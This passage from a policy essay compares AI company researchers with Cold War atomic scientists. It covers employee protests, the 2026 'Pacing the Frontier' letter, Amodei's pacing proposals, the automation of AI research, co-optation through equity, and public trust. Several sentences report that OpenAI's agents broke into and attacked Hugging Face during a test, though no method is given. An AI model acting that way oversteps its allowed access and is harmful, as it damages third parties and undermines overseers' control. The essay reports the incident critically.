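In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud computing contract, but this is harder to attribute to the protest. Google cited its new principles but also said that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might have lost anyway. The employees changed what Google did for a few years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025.

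Two of the Google employees who later campaigned against a censored search engine for China anticipated this problem. They called protesting against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, suggests that such resistance has weakened as AI companies have taken on more military work. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which it would hardly have risked in 2018. When the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.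 OpenAI still made its own deal with the Pentagon.

Unlike the Maven letter, the 2026 letter had signatories from rival companies, but it asked for more. In 2018 Google could give up a small contract without much risk. By 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon could expect the government to punish it and a competitor to take the work.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that this could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for setting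 the pace of automated AI research.

The open letter from frontier lab employees had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). It had 1,224 a day later, when Zvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Many of the signatories were senior, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

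OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the Maven letter, by contrast, employees demanded something their managers did not want to give. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked their employers for nothing and did not threaten to stop work. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a global pause, so its employees were following the company on this subject.

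In Belfield's terms, the signatories acted as experts rather than as workers. They had plenty of access, since Altman was discussing the same issue with White House officials that week. But The Decoder points out that they disagree with one another. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, but Leo Gao of OpenAI, a signatory, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". They could all sign because the statement asked only for the ability to slow down later.

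The signatories were asking the government to begin for AI the kind of work that Hans Bethe and others had done in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests. This was sensible, because governments are reluctant to sign agreements they can't check, which is one reason the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering questions about recipes.

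The government has not publicly agreed to do it. CBS News reported in September that the White House was pressing ahead with advanced AI because of a prevailing belief that the United States must stay ahead of China. Later that month the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel is a useful step, but it is not a tool for setting the pace of research, and nothing published connects it with the statement. Trump showed little interest in working with China. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September also came after the statement, but its audits and board committees are a different remedy.

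State politicians were friendlier. In early September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. The lawmakers were responding to the summer's incidents and had worried about AI for years, so the employees can't take credit for their concern. But the employees may have given them the vocabulary, since few politicians talked about "pacing the frontier" before July and the phrase was common by the autumn.

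This is a change in how people discuss AI, and it may matter later, as Szilard's ideas did. But no known government decision would have been different without the statement. The signatories could argue in public, like the scientists of 1945, but they had no political ally like McMahon. The politician they most needed to persuade believed that slowing down would mean losing to China.

### A researcher who runs the company

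If Burja and Lerangis are right, Amodei should have more influence than any of his employees, because he trained as a scientist and can make decisions himself. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, is a good test of this because each of its three steps required a different group of people to agree.

He said his views had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought that within six to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

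As a first step, Amodei wanted every leading company to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, who would check whether the company followed its own safety rules. He could decide this for Anthropic himself, and he committed to it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The promise came so soon after the essay that Amodei probably deserves credit for it, although Altman said OpenAI had already spent weeks discussing how to slow down.

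The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and he asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that they could. The heads of the main rival companies praised the idea. However, Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, a Greek summary of a *Washington Post* report, says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a common standards body before he published, and Hassabis had proposed one in July. So if the companies do create such a body, the essay will not have been the main cause.

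The third step was coordination with China, in stages from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which required both governments to take part. Trump rejected the whole idea within three days and called the fear of AI a hoax. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's development. It had some grounds for suspicion, because he also wanted tighter controls on the chips China could buy.

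Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compares the result to Oppenheimer's conflict with Truman. The comparison roughly fits Amodei's dealings with Washington and Beijing, since he is a famous expert with excellent access and the president said no. But Truman's decision bound every American weapons laboratory, whereas Trump's refusal did not oblige Anthropic to keep going at full speed.

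Amodei showed this on 30 November, when he published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It will delay the training further if the improvements are not good enough by January.

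Competition limits even a chief executive's freedom to act. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that people have time to study the new model. His own company, Anthropic, is testing a wait of 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter as long.

Amodei's position also gives people a reason to discount what he says. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules he proposes would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, which could not afford to comply. Franck had no financial stake in his proposal to demonstrate the atomic bomb on a barren island.

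Amodei's three steps therefore turned out much as Burja and Lerangis would predict. He got what he could order himself and a promise from one competitor, but the steps that needed a government have made no progress so far. Even a scientist with his own company needs allies in Washington for everything outside it.

### When AI does the research

Rival companies copy Anthropic partly because they compete with it for staff. In his second essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have named a practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The method may still work, because a rival that is short of researchers can't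 easily tell which candidates are sincere. It gives researchers influence without a protest or petition, as long as companies need to hire them.

AI companies may need their researchers less in future. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and Scientific American notes that Anthropic sees the human role shrinking at each step of building AI. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, up from a few percent before early 2025, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before. These are the company's own figures. An increase in code also does not imply an equal increase in research, because deciding which experiment to run may take years of experience but little code.

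Nothing like this happened to the atomic scientists, because the bombs they built did none of the design work on later bombs. Los Alamos used early electronic computers for its hydrogen bomb calculations, but the computers did the arithmetic and physicists still did the design.

Belfield expected that researchers would lose bargaining power if universities trained too many of them. AI could have the same effect much faster. He also argued that researchers had bargaining power because a company could not carry on with a skeleton crew, but automation could change that. Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research and half of the researchers walk out. If AI can continue without them, the company loses half of the remaining 20%, or a tenth of its output. If a person has to plan and check everything AI does, the company still loses half, as it would have before automation.

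At present the companies seem closer to the second case. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with more than half of the research tasks it measured in October. Anthropic's staff has also grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, while Claude took over most of the company's coding. Not all of the new employees are researchers, but a company that could do without people would not be hiring them so fast or paying them so much. For now automation may even give the best researchers more influence, since each one directs far more work and would be a greater loss.

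That advantage would disappear if AI learned to plan and check its own experiments. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees got Altman back because the board could not run the company without them. A board with an automated research staff could let them go. They would lose the influence that comes from being hard to replace, which worked against Project Maven. They could still use their expertise to testify to Congress or talk to the press, but that kind of influence has so far achieved little in Washington.

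The Chicago scientists wrote their report when the Army no longer needed much from them. AI researchers who want a say in how companies use automated research would do better to get binding promises while the researchers are still hard to replace. The waiting period Amodei proposes might be one of the more valuable promises. If the law required people to examine each new model before it helped build the next, companies would have to keep employing people who could examine it.

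## Which lessons about co-optation carry over?

A researcher who stays at an AI company to win binding promises may come to want what the company wants before she gets them. Co-optation in this sense requires a change of purpose, which is hard to see from outside. A company can also end up with agreeable experts because it hires people who already agree, rewards them well, or controls their research funding. The experts may also have learned to use its vocabulary, or believe that a rival would do worse. All of this happened among the atomic scientists to some degree. AI researchers also have equity, which greatly strengthens some of these pressures and barely strengthens others.

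### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

In *Strange Stability*, Benjamin Wilson argues that leading Cold War advisers ended up serving the arms race they claimed to restrain. He writes about the physicists and social scientists who created the field of arms control in the late 1950s. Their central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither superpower would strike first, even in a crisis. They wanted both sides to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that each could always retaliate.

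In *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), a Harvard Gazette interview, Wilson says Cold War arms-control advisers represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors, although the usual history treats them as independent thinkers. He says they always argued for more research to make better weapons. They dismissed disarmament as utopian because nobody could verify it and the first country to rearm would have a big advantage, a position that was convenient for the organisations that developed the weapons.

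According to Matias, Wilson called the advisers' position the "doctrine of development without deployment". An adviser could oppose deploying a weapon, which made him look like a critic, and still support the research, which kept the contractors in business.

Wilson's best-known example is missile defence. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued in *Scientific American* that an attacker could get past such a system, for instance by using decoys. The article made them famous as insiders who had broken with the Pentagon. But in Wilson's account, as Matias tells it, their first draft supported the system and the magazine's editors turned them into opponents. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers.

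These claims are disputed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article by Wilson in January 2026 and then four critical replies, including one by Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both physicists, and one by Garwin's son. Another was by the nuclear historian Barton Bernstein, who re-examined some of Wilson's documents in *Responsibility in scholarship* (Bernstein, 2026) and read them differently. Wilson says Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence in 1960, but Bernstein finds the letter behind this claim ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.

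Bernstein also objects to Wilson's use of a 1965 report by a panel of presidential science advisers. The panel recommended more design work and research, but it also warned that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage", and Wilson left out that warning. Garwin did not hide his technical role either. In July 1969 he wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard, Sentinel's successor, and told them he had contributed to the ideas behind it.

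Bernstein is less convincing on money. He doubts that Garwin, who joined IBM in 1952, consulted for any outside defence contractor after about that year. *Richard Garwin* (Aaserud, 1986), an interview with Garwin, covers his consulting for Avco and Convair, two companies that worked on missiles. Avco opened its missile research laboratory only in 1955, so at least the Avco work probably came later than Bernstein thinks. IBM was also a large defence contractor. The government has since closed Bethe's papers, which contain some of Wilson's most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it there.

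Wilson has probably shown that the advisers had closer ties to the weapons business than their admirers realised, but not that the ties changed their minds. A physicist who thought missile defence wouldn't work, but feared that the Soviets might find a way, could honestly favour research without deployment. Wilson himself says the advisers served forces they claimed to oppose "sometimes without realizing they were doing it", and their work could have had that effect even if their aims never changed.

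AI companies now have a version of development without deployment. OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 soon followed. But an unreleased AI model can do harm, unlike an interceptor that stays in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and companies use unreleased models to help build new ones. A researcher who objects only to releasing a model therefore leaves more of the danger in place than a physicist who objected only to deploying Sentinel.

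### Who gets in

An institution doesn't need to change people's minds if it admits only those who agree with it. The Q clearance kept out many physicists with left-wing pasts, who were presumably more likely than their colleagues to object to the arms race. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) also reports that federal spending on basic research tripled between 1960 and 1968, and that 21 universities received more than half of the funding.

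Selection explains less about the weapons laboratories. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, did fieldwork among Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). They included liberals, churchgoers and people who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had come for the interesting problems and the equipment, and had not thought hard about the ethics of nuclear weapons before they arrived. At Livermore they learned to see the bomb as a device for preventing war, so they saw improving it as work for peace. Gusterson compares nuclear tests to initiation rites. A young designer whose device worked gained standing among his colleagues and confidence that people could control these weapons.

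Most of these scientists had not come to restrain anything, so they were not strictly co-opted. But Gusterson's account shows how a laboratory could give people a purpose without bribing or threatening them. The same could happen to a safety researcher who spends a year preparing a model for release with colleagues she likes. She would share their relief when the release went well, and each release that caused no disaster would make the next seem safer.

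AI companies probably select for agreement more strongly than Livermore did, because AI researchers argue about the danger before they apply for jobs. People who think nobody should build superintelligence will rarely apply to a company that is trying to, while people who think careful developers should build it first may well apply to Anthropic. The company can then be full of people who sincerely agree with its strategy, but their agreement is poor evidence that the strategy is right.

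Equity adds to this selection over time. Money explains little about why Anthropic's earliest employees joined, but recruits in 2026 had a good idea of what the shares might be worth. Because equity vests gradually, it also rewards people for staying. Those with the strongest objections are the most likely to leave early, as Jacob Coxon did.

### What insiders stood to lose

The atomic scientists' main reward was access, which an adviser could hope to keep as long as he didn't embarrass the officials who gave it. Joel Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* describes how, during the missile defence debate, officials publicly misrepresented how well Sentinel and then Safeguard would work, while the scientific advice they had received stayed confidential. In return for access, an adviser who kept quiet lent his reputation to official claims he might know to be false.

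Garwin also criticised the Nixon administration's plan for a supersonic airliner, as Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* recalls, and in 1973 Nixon abolished the science advisory committee on which Garwin had served. A co-opted adviser would have tried to avoid such a loss. But Garwin could take the risk more easily than most, because IBM still employed him and other parts of the government kept asking for his help.

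The work itself was also a reward. Ted Taylor, who designed bombs at Los Alamos, told Rhodes about the team feeling among the people who developed the hydrogen bomb. At his security hearing, Oppenheimer explained why he had dropped his technical objections to the bomb: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Many AI researchers would recognise the feeling, which doesn't depend on holding equity.

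For most AI company employees, equity has replaced official access as the main reward. They don't meet presidents and have no clearance to lose. An adviser who criticised a weapon could lose his access whether or not anyone believed him, whereas an employee who criticises her company in general terms keeps her vested shares and loses money mainly if investors or regulators take her seriously. She therefore has a financial interest in her criticism having no effect. Leaving doesn't remove this conflict, because a former employee's shares still rise and fall with the company.

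The people at the top have equity as well as access. Dario Amodei has a fortune in Anthropic shares and can also get a hearing in Washington. No atomic scientist had both, though the consultants Wilson describes had something similar on a smaller scale.

### Military money and company money

Historians have argued for decades about whether rewards of this kind changed physics itself. In the early 1950s, the Defense Department and the AEC supplied well over 90% of the federal money for university research in the physical sciences. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money had redirected the whole discipline towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, such as the maser, a forerunner of the laser. Forman wrote that physicists believed they were choosing their own problems, but that they had lost control of their field.

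Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman's argument assumes physics had a natural course and the military diverted it from that course. Nobody can say what American physicists would have studied without the Cold War. Kevles also thought the physicists were partners in creating the national security state rather than its victims, and that military agencies paid for a lot of excellent basic research with no obvious use in weapons.

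Forman can show that the funder's interests affected which subjects grew, even though Kevles is right that there is no physics untouched by military funding to compare with. According to AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018), Nicolaas Bloembergen, Charles Townes and other defence consultants studied in the early 1960s whether lasers could shoot down missiles. This work launched nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light interacts with matter, and Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize. Wilson's 2015 article *The Consultants* argues that "patronage" is too simple a word for this, since the same small group moved between secret and open work and built the field themselves. Nonlinear optics was good science that physicists chose freely, but it would probably have grown more slowly if the Pentagon hadn't wanted a laser weapon.

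Meredith Whittaker (2021), a former Google employee who helped organise protests there, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that a few companies control the data and computing that modern AI needs, and so influence what universities study and what the public learns about the AI business. She compares this with the US military's dominance of Cold War research, including its punishment of dissenters. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* adds that the field's belief in ever larger models benefits the companies that can afford to build them.

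Whittaker goes too far when she attributes the past decade's advances mainly to concentrated data and computing power rather than scientific breakthroughs. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, was a new idea when Google researchers published it in 2017. But it became valuable because it kept improving with more computing power, so her main point still holds.

Her worry about dissent had a recent example. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Frank Oppenheimer suffered worse, but he lost his post over his politics rather than his research.

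Some quantitative evidence suggests that companies influence AI research. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that company research covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. Companies also favoured methods that need a lot of data and computing, and paid less attention to AI's social and ethical effects. Houssard's finding that joint papers tend to address companies' questions also suggests this influence. Neither result proves that company money changed anyone's choice of topic, because people who already liked large models had good reason to work with companies.

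The companies also hire many of the people best able to challenge them. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citation counts. Inside a company, the choice of topics can narrow again. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* that he has heard of Google absorbing projects into Gemini, its main model, if they were close enough to it. This is hearsay, but one would expect a company to do it.

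Control over computing and models affects academics more than equity does, since most professors own no shares in a private AI company. A professor who wants to study an unreleased model must ask the company that made it, whereas a physicist in 1955 could at least apply to the Navy if the Air Force rejected a proposal, and could publish the results of unclassified work.

Equity may become a larger problem for outside critics. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. If even a small part goes to organisations that work on AI safety, many of the groups most likely to scrutinise the company will depend on money from its success. A small charity could then hesitate to call for Anthropic to shut down, even if its donors attached no conditions.

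### Stability then, safety now

People can agree on a word without noticing that they want different things. According to CISAC's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, early arms controllers disputed what "stability" meant. The engineer Jerome Wiesner wanted comprehensive control systems that would keep correcting the arms race, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Strategic analysts meant a more static condition in which neither side would attack because the other could always retaliate. The analysts' meaning won, and it allowed both sides to keep their arsenals.

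Strategists could also use the idea of stability to justify new weapons. Wilson found that they were recommending protected missiles before they had a theory of stability to support them. He says they later used the idea flexibly, often to defend policies they preferred for other reasons. By this reasoning, a new submarine improved stability because it made retaliation more certain, while disarmament reduced stability.

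Matias thinks "safety" and "alignment" may play a similar role in AI. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly to get AI to do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a clumsy text predictor into ChatGPT, and the commercial race followed. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has since argued that critics overstate how much it sped up the industry and that researchers needed to solve this simple problem before they could tackle harder ones.

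He may be right, but the example shows why outsiders learn so little from the label "safety research". Research that makes a model more obedient is useful for safety and also makes the model easier to sell, while research that might show a model is too dangerous to train can only cost the company money. Both count as safety work, so a company that expands the first kind can truthfully say it is spending more on safety.

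Equity does little to spread such a vocabulary. Livermore's weapons designers learned theirs without owning shares, and AI graduate students who have never worked at a company learn theirs the same way. But equity does give employees a reason not to ask which kind of safety research they are doing.

### The belief that a rival would do worse

Belfield, who wrote about AI researchers' early successes, has also warned them about believing they are in a race. In both of his historical examples, the race was largely imaginary. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out programme. In the late 1950s, American analysts feared a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles ready by the early 1960s. A secret estimate in September 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the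 United States had about 40.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on the missile gap at RAND, a think tank that the Air Force funded. It was the wrong problem, but he worked hard on it. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls working 70 hours a week and not bothering to join the generous pension scheme, because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. When a former teacher accused him of selling out for a high salary, he replied sincerely that he would gladly work there for nothing.

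Correcting an overestimate of a rival is not enough to stop the work. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost nobody followed him. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that there was no missile gap. By then people had careers, contracts and new reasons to continue.

The race between AI companies is real, since the lead keeps changing hands, and it includes Chinese companies. But the belief that a rival would do worse with the technology needs checking. Employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all believe this about the other two companies, and at most one group can be right. Anthropic has built this belief into its rules, under which it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

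Bethe used the same reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. He opposed it publicly in 1950, but Garwin (2006) recalls in *The Secret Hans* that by the summer of 1951 Bethe was at Los Alamos, helping to find out whether it was feasible. Bethe later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he might do more for disarmament from the inside. He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

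Equity makes the argument about rivals more attractive, because an employee who accepts it can do what she thinks is right and get rich. Ellsberg's offer to work for nothing suggests that the belief can motivate people without money. The money matters more when the evidence changes. Unlike a RAND analyst who realised that there was no missile gap, an AI researcher who decides that her company is no safer than its rivals may have to give up a fortune as well as a theory.

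### What safety researchers say they change

Safety researchers inside AI companies can reasonably reply, as Anthropic did in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. METR's staff had seen only older models and were surprised by Anthropic's pace, which supports this argument.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a more modest case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a company in a hurry that mostly ignores the danger but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They couldn't stop the company, but they could watch its models for bad behaviour and add safeguards that take little effort but that nobody else would bother with. If they left in protest, the company would carry on without the safeguards.

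Some insiders also recognise the risk to themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. In an essay announcing the move, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building something with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He also discussed whether working there would distort his thinking or make him less free to speak. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon that Anthropic had no plan yet, which also suggests that employees can keep beliefs their employer might find awkward. But Anthropic's managers can quite easily tolerate alarming beliefs in employees who keep doing their jobs.

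Insiders have had mixed success in changing what their companies do. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team had never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month after the people leading it resigned. But in 2026, OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because of the results of internal tests. Employees had to design those tests and report a result that management didn't want, although managers had strong reasons to listen after the attack on Hugging Face.

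Better evidence would be a record of what safety staff asked for, how much the company would have had to give up to grant each request, and what managers decided. If managers regularly granted requests that required large sacrifices, without pressure from a scandal, the case for working inside would be strong. If they granted only requests that required little, the staff would still do some good, but they would also make the company look safer than it is, much as silent advisers did for Sentinel. Embedded evaluators could keep this record because they would see the refused requests as well as the granted ones.

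### How to tell co-optation from agreement

A researcher sincerely agrees with her employer if she would hold the same view without the job and the shares. Nobody can observe that directly, but sincere agreement and co-optation should look different over time. A researcher who follows the evidence will sometimes change her mind in ways that go against the company's interest. If her standards loosen each time the company is about to break them, without new evidence to justify the change, something other than evidence is probably influencing her.

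Another check is to compare a company researcher's views with those of people who know as much but have no stake in the company. If embedded evaluators study the same model and are far more worried than the staff, the staff's confidence may come from their position. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators have interests too and may depend on the company for access.

Another test is whether people's views change after they leave a job. Taylor began to support abolishing nuclear weapons in the 1960s, after he had moved from designing bombs to a Defense Department job where he learned what they would do. If many AI researchers become more critical soon after they sell their shares or retire, their earlier agreement was probably not all sincere. But people also leave because they have already changed their minds, so it matters which came first.

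Even a long and well-documented career can leave it unclear whether a scientist was co-opted. In 1995, Bethe called on scientists everywhere to stop developing and making nuclear weapons, which went well beyond opposing their deployment. Wilson's supporters might point out that he was 89 and had no weapons contracts to protect. But the Soviet Union had also ceased to exist, so an honest adviser had good reason to change his advice.

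AI researchers could make it easier to judge whether they have been co-opted. Before joining a company, a researcher could list which actions by the company would lead her to resign, and give a dated copy to a friend with no financial stake in the company. She might later have good reasons to change the list, but she would have to explain them to that friend.

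## Which lessons about credibility carry over?

A friend with a dated list can judge one researcher, but voters and senators can't know thousands of researchers that well. They still have to decide whom to believe when one researcher warns that AI could kill everybody and another promises that it won't. Americans had the same problem with the atomic scientists, and for a few years after 1945 they listened to those scientists with unusual respect. AI researchers have only some of the qualities that earned that respect. However, outsiders can test much of what AI researchers build, which they couldn't do with a bomb.

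### Why people believed the physicists

People believed the physicists mainly because the bomb had worked. A physicist who claimed in 1944 that a few kilograms of metal could destroy a city would have sounded like a crank. A year later people had seen the photographs of Hiroshima, so they took seriously the physicists' next prediction, that other countries would soon have bombs.

AI researchers have a visible success too, since anyone can talk to their models. But a model's skill at writing emails and code doesn't show that its successors could kill anybody. Interconnects points out that the bomb was a clear target, while much of the worry about AI rests on forecasts of how future systems will behave. It adds that people who worry seldom name the measurements that would alarm them. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face has given them a concrete incident to cite, though it hurt nobody physically.

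The physicists also knew things the law forbade others to know. On 12 August 1945 the government published an account of the project by Henry Smyth, the physicist who later dissented in the Oppenheimer case. It explained the general science but left out how to build a bomb, so readers learned enough to see how much more the physicists knew.

Finally, the physicists didn't seem to have anything to gain. Those who campaigned for international control were asking their government to give up its lead, and most of them lived on professors' salaries. Some leading advisers later had contracts with weapons makers, but few members of the public knew. The bomb also brought physics as a whole a lot of research money, because the government was frightened. The physicists were therefore less disinterested than they looked, but credibility depends on which interests the audience can see.

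Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin advised presidents long after Oppenheimer's hearing, so *Interconnects* oversimplifies when it dates the end of scientists' influence over security policy to that event. But the hearing did show the public that officials could declare the most famous of these experts unfit to keep a secret.

### Arguments from secret knowledge

A physicist with a clearance could say that secret facts supported him, and nobody without a clearance could check. This argument was effective until another physicist with a clearance contradicted him.

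In August 1963 the Senate held hearings on the test ban treaty. Edward Teller opposed it, partly because he thought the United States needed tests in the atmosphere to develop missile defences. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos since 1945, supported it. Both men had spent their careers on nuclear weapons and had seen much of the same secret data. The senators could not judge the physics themselves or show the data to an uncleared physicist of their choice. They approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and the qualified support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff probably influenced the vote more than either physicist's calculations.

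Employees of AI companies can also appeal to hidden knowledge, because they use new models months before customers do. But their secrets tend to become public sooner. If an executive claims that next spring's model will do a week's work unaided, customers can test the claim when the model is released. By contrast, some of the weapons data behind the 1963 argument is still secret.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

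When an AI researcher with several million dollars in shares warns that AI could end civilisation, critics have reason to suspect that the warning is an advertisement. A product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and investors will pay a lot for a share of it. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and inflates a company's claims about its own technology.

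The warning may also invite rules that favour large firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and use it to keep competitors out. A $5 million safety audit would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, accused big technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction to win rules that would hold back competitors. Dario Amodei's critics now say much the same about his proposals.

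Some of the people who warn about AI were worried before they had anything to sell, which is one reply to the suspicion that their warnings are marketing. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. People outside the companies give similar warnings, including Yoshua Bengio, the professor who chairs the International AI Safety Report. It would be odd for academics to share the fear if it were only marketing.

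The warnings have also worked badly as advertising to the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, only 11% of Americans thought AI was having a positive effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This only partly answers the charge that the warnings are advertising, because a company can frighten the public and still impress investors and recruits, as Anthropic evidently has.

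The charge that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors is stronger for some rules than for others. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to protect them from start-ups. OpenAI opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the charge, though a company may want weak rules and oppose strong ones. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The bootleggers wanted less competition, but their self-interest didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

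So the critics are right to discount the warnings, but they should discount some much more than others, depending on whether the statement would raise or lower the value of the speaker's shares. American courts sometimes admit second-hand evidence of a statement that hurt the speaker's own finances, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. A researcher who says that AI in general is terrifyingly powerful may raise the value of her shares, but she will probably lower it if she says her employer's new model has a fault that the company hasn't fixed. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that there was a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade, he was warning about AI in general rather than criticizing an Anthropic product.

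By the same reasoning, when a researcher owns shares in her employer, people should be more suspicious of her reassurances than of her warnings. Any shareholder would like customers and regulators to believe that the company's safeguards are adequate.

### Whom Americans trust

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 3% of a national sample of adults had "a lot" of trust in the leaders of these companies and 21% had "some", while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm. That poll questioned 1,277 adults online over the four days to 20 September, with a margin of error of three points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*.

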